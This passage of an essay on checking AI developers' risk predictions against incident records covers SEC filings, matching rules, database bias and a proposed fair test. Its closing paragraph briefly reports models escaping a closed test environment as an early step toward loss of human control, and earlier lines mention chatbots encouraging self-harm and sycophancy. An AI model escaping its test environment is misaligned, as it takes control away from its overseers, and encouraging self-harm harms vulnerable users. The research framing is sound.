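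Disclosure varied widely by kind of harm. Companies disclosed the risk type, before or after the incident, for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack. They did so for 2% of social system harms (four of 169 incidents), which include damage to the supply of reliable information, to democratic processes and to the distribution of power.

This gap was tested against chance by randomly reassigning the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. Companies would then have disclosed 29% of the social system harms in advance, compared with the 1% they actually disclosed.

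Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies mention a harm in their filings when someone can make them pay for it. A customer can sue over a crash, but few people can sue a search engine for weakening the press. Fraud fits this explanation. It made up a large share of the incidents in the study by Rao and colleagues, and companies' filings missed 42% of fraud incidents. Victims of a deepfake advertisement can lose their savings, but American law largely protects the platform that showed it. A company may therefore understand fraud well and still have little to tell its investors about it.

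The share of missed incidents fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but probably not because most companies had learned from their mistakes. Of the 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of risk, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and only 6% followed an incident of the same type at that company within the previous year. Companies seem to have responded more to public discussion of AI than to their own failures. For social system harms, the share missed barely fell, from 99% before 2024 to 96% since.

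### What counts as a match?

Somebody has to decide how closely an entry must resemble a harm before it counts as a correct prediction. Allmendinger and colleagues tried two looser rules as well as their own:

| An incident counts as disclosed if the company mentioned | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same risk type (24 types) | 50% | 33% | 98% |
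| Anything in the same broad area (7 areas) | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm at all | 26% | 20% | 33% |

The order is the same under every rule, but the size of the gap varies. With seven areas, a company that warns about a chatbot's wrong answers gets credit for foreseeing damage to the press, because both come under misinformation. This makes the stricter rule easier to defend, though the 98% still partly reflects how MIT happened to divide its list.

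Even the stricter rule counts an incident as covered when the company's warning was vague. In January 2023, a few weeks before it opened the preview of Bing Chat, Microsoft wrote in a filing that "AI algorithms may be flawed." Bing Chat then made things up in long conversations, and the incident counts as covered, although the warning was too general to help the Bing team decide how long a test conversation should be. The main coder checked 94 covered incidents and found that the filing described the harm in 89 of them, but only in general terms in 43 of those.

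Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, looked at filings from the 12 months after 307 incidents. They were studying whether companies report incidents, not whether they foresee them, but their results show how much a matching rule can do:

| Loosest kind of disclosure accepted | Incidents that count |
|---|---|
| The company describes the incident itself | 4 (1%) |
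| It describes a direct legal consequence | 7 (2%) |
| It mentions the same technology and the same harm in general terms | 91 (30%) |
| It mentions one or the other in general terms | 285 (93%) |

The same filings can therefore support a claim that companies disclose almost nothing or almost everything, depending on the rule. Researchers who choose the rule after seeing the data could get nearly any result they wanted.

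### Public statements and private lists

Neither of the two main studies used a list of risks that a team had written for itself. Developers, who may be large companies or individuals, write model cards for people who download a model. A developer who left the template blank may still have worried about the model's risks.

Companies write the risk sections of their filings for investors. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at 383 disclosed incidents in which the AI system had failed or reached its limits. For 245 of them, the relevant passages mentioned harm only to the company itself. Amazon is so large that an injury can be terrible for a warehouse worker and make no difference to its share price, and it had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents. The sample also leaves out companies that don't file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which the databases link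 to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

A missing entry therefore doesn't prove that nobody foresaw the harm. Staff may have set the risk aside, been overruled or avoided writing it down for legal reasons, and the filing would look the same in each case.

Whether a company seems to have foreseen a harm can also depend on which document a researcher reads. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's rules for its models covered sycophancy but its release checks didn't, so a researcher who read only the release checks could conclude that the company hadn't foreseen the harm.

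### How harms get into a database

Both studies also rely on incident databases for their record of what went wrong. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six hurdles that a harm has to clear before it appears in one:

1. Somebody can detect the harm.
2. Somebody recognises that AI was involved.
3. A record of it survives.
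4. The record reaches someone who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The harm fits the database's definition of an incident.

The effects of the six hurdles multiply. If 80% of dramatic harms clear each hurdle but only 30% of quiet ones do, 26% of the dramatic harms (0.8⁶) and 0.07% of the quiet ones (0.3⁶) get into the database. If the two kinds were equally common in the world, the database would have about 360 dramatic harms for every quiet one.

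At the clinic, a missed heart attack could clear all six hurdles, because it leaves a death, a grieving family and perhaps a local reporter covering it. The longer wait for patients who write short messages in a second language would probably not clear the first, because those patients can't see that others waited less.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which classified 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving minors, shows the same bias in real data. The most common specific harm to a child was sexualisation (316 incidents), followed by sexual exploitation (131). Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79. In one case, pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. Journalists could report a date, identifiable victims and a criminal investigation. They have nothing comparable to report when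 a child gradually stops seeing friends because a chatbot is easier company.

Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that dependence, subtle persuasion and long-term emotional problems are probably undercounted, and that their ranking describes public reports, not how often children are harmed. Every account in their data comes from a third party, such as a journalist or a regulator, rather than from a child. A team that used these counts to set its priorities would do well on deepfakes but might neglect dependence. Tools that show developers past incidents, such as the one by Tang and colleagues, could pass on the same gaps.

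Raw counts also reflect both how harmful a system is and how many people use it. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the two for American users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimated that these conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%.

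For 2024, the AI Incident Database had two matching entries, both suicides. Most of the 2.4 million conversations presumably didn't end in injury, so the two figures measure different things. The estimates are also rough because the researchers had to assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, since not much better data is public. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers disclose only limited information about how people use their models, and that the main incident databases are voluntary and don't work well together. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that inconsistent definitions and categories make incidents hard to compare.

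These gaps make it difficult to call any entry on a list wrong. In the comparison by Rao and colleagues, overreliance and loss of agency made up 7% of the risks researchers listed but 2% of incidents. They describe the researchers as forward-looking, since such harms take time to appear and rarely make the news. That may be right, but when researchers listed a risk less often than the incidents would suggest, as with malicious use, they call it a blind spot. Interpreted this way, the comparison can show that researchers underestimated a risk but not that they overestimated one.

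Records of past harm are least useful for checking predictions of rare catastrophes. Suppose a lab lists an attack with an AI-designed disease, and the true risk is 1% a year. There is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without an attack, compared with 100% if the risk were zero. Ten years without an attack therefore tell us very little about whether the risk is real. It would take about 300 years for a 1% annual risk to have a 95% chance of producing at least one attack. If the lab's safeguards work, even that long a record can't show whether the danger was real, because there would be no attacks in either case.

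### A fairer test

Researchers in other fields have checked predictions against outcomes. In Britain, developers of large building projects may have to publish an environmental statement before they start. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, compared 865 predictions from 28 projects with what happened. They could check only 488, or 56%, and 79% of those were accurate or nearly so. Quoting the 79% alone would be misleading because it leaves out the 377 predictions they could not check.

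Drug regulation offers a better form of list. *Longitudinal Descriptive Analysis of Dynamic Changes in Safety Concerns* followed 38 drugs for eight years after their approval in Japan. At approval, the companies' plans listed 333 safety concerns: 155 known risks, 119 possible risks and 59 important gaps in knowledge. An AI team could use the same three headings. A gap such as "We don't know how patients type when they are in severe pain" is worth writing down even though it isn't a prediction, and someone can check later whether the team found out.

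A fair test of AI teams' lists would need at least five things:

1. **Dated internal lists.** Before release, each team gives its full list to an outsider, including the scenarios it put out of scope and its reasons.
2. **Matching rules agreed in advance.** Judges who don't know which team wrote an entry decide whether it describes a harm that occurred. "AI algorithms may be flawed" should not count.
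3. **A search that doesn't depend on the news.** The clinic could compare its bookings with hospital admissions, and ring a random sample of patients, including some who gave up on the assistant.
4. **A count of false alarms.** Otherwise the best strategy is to list everything.
5. **A record of harms prevented.** If a tester reproduces a harm before launch and the developer fixes it, the team should get credit even though no patient was hurt.

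Cybersecurity warnings have already shown the fourth point in practice. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that companies' warnings about cybersecurity used to be associated with later breaches. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began to include these warnings regardless of their exposure, and the association weakened. AI companies could likewise reduce their missed incidents to zero by copying all 24 types of risk into every filing.

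Suppose two teams separately write lists for the clinic's assistant. The clinic acts on both lists, and judges go through the records two years later. All the numbers here are invented:

| Result | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit: listed, and it happened | 4 | 6 |
| Prevented: listed, reproduced in a test and fixed | 2 | 2 |
| False alarm: listed, but a proper search found no case | 5 | 45 |
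| Undecided: too rare or too vague to judge | 1 | 7 |
| **Total entries on the list** | **12** | **60** |
| Miss: it happened, but wasn't listed | 4 | 2 |

Eight harms occurred and two more were prevented, so there were ten for the teams to identify. Team A listed six of them (60%) and Team B listed eight (80%). But of the entries the judges could decide, 6 of Team A's 11 were correct (55%), compared with 8 of Team B's 53 (15%). Without the record of prevented harms, two correct entries on each list would have counted as false alarms, and Team A's share of correct entries would have fallen from 55% to 36%.

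Which list is better depends on how long the extra entries take to check and which harms they identify. If each false alarm takes half a day to investigate, Team B's list requires 20 more working days than Team A's and identifies two more harms. That time is well spent if one of them is the missed heart attack, but not if both are double bookings. The judges should therefore record how severe each harm was. One clinic is also too small a test, because a difference of two harms out of ten could easily be luck. Researchers would need to test several dozen products, with several teams for each.

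Companies would have to agree to take part, but they have legal reasons not to put possible harms in writing. An outsider who holds the lists would probably have to promise not to release them to regulators or to people suing the company, but a court might not respect that promise. Starting with products from public bodies or universities would be easier, although their lists might differ from those of a company in a hurry to launch.

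At a frontier lab, most of the severe risks on the list would end up in the "undecided" row. Judges could still check the early steps of each scenario, which should happen more often than the catastrophe. For example, a scenario in which a model escapes human control may begin with the model getting out of a closed test environment. OpenAI's models did that in 2026, so a lab that had written down this step beforehand could count it as a hit, even though the rest of the scenario hasn't happened.
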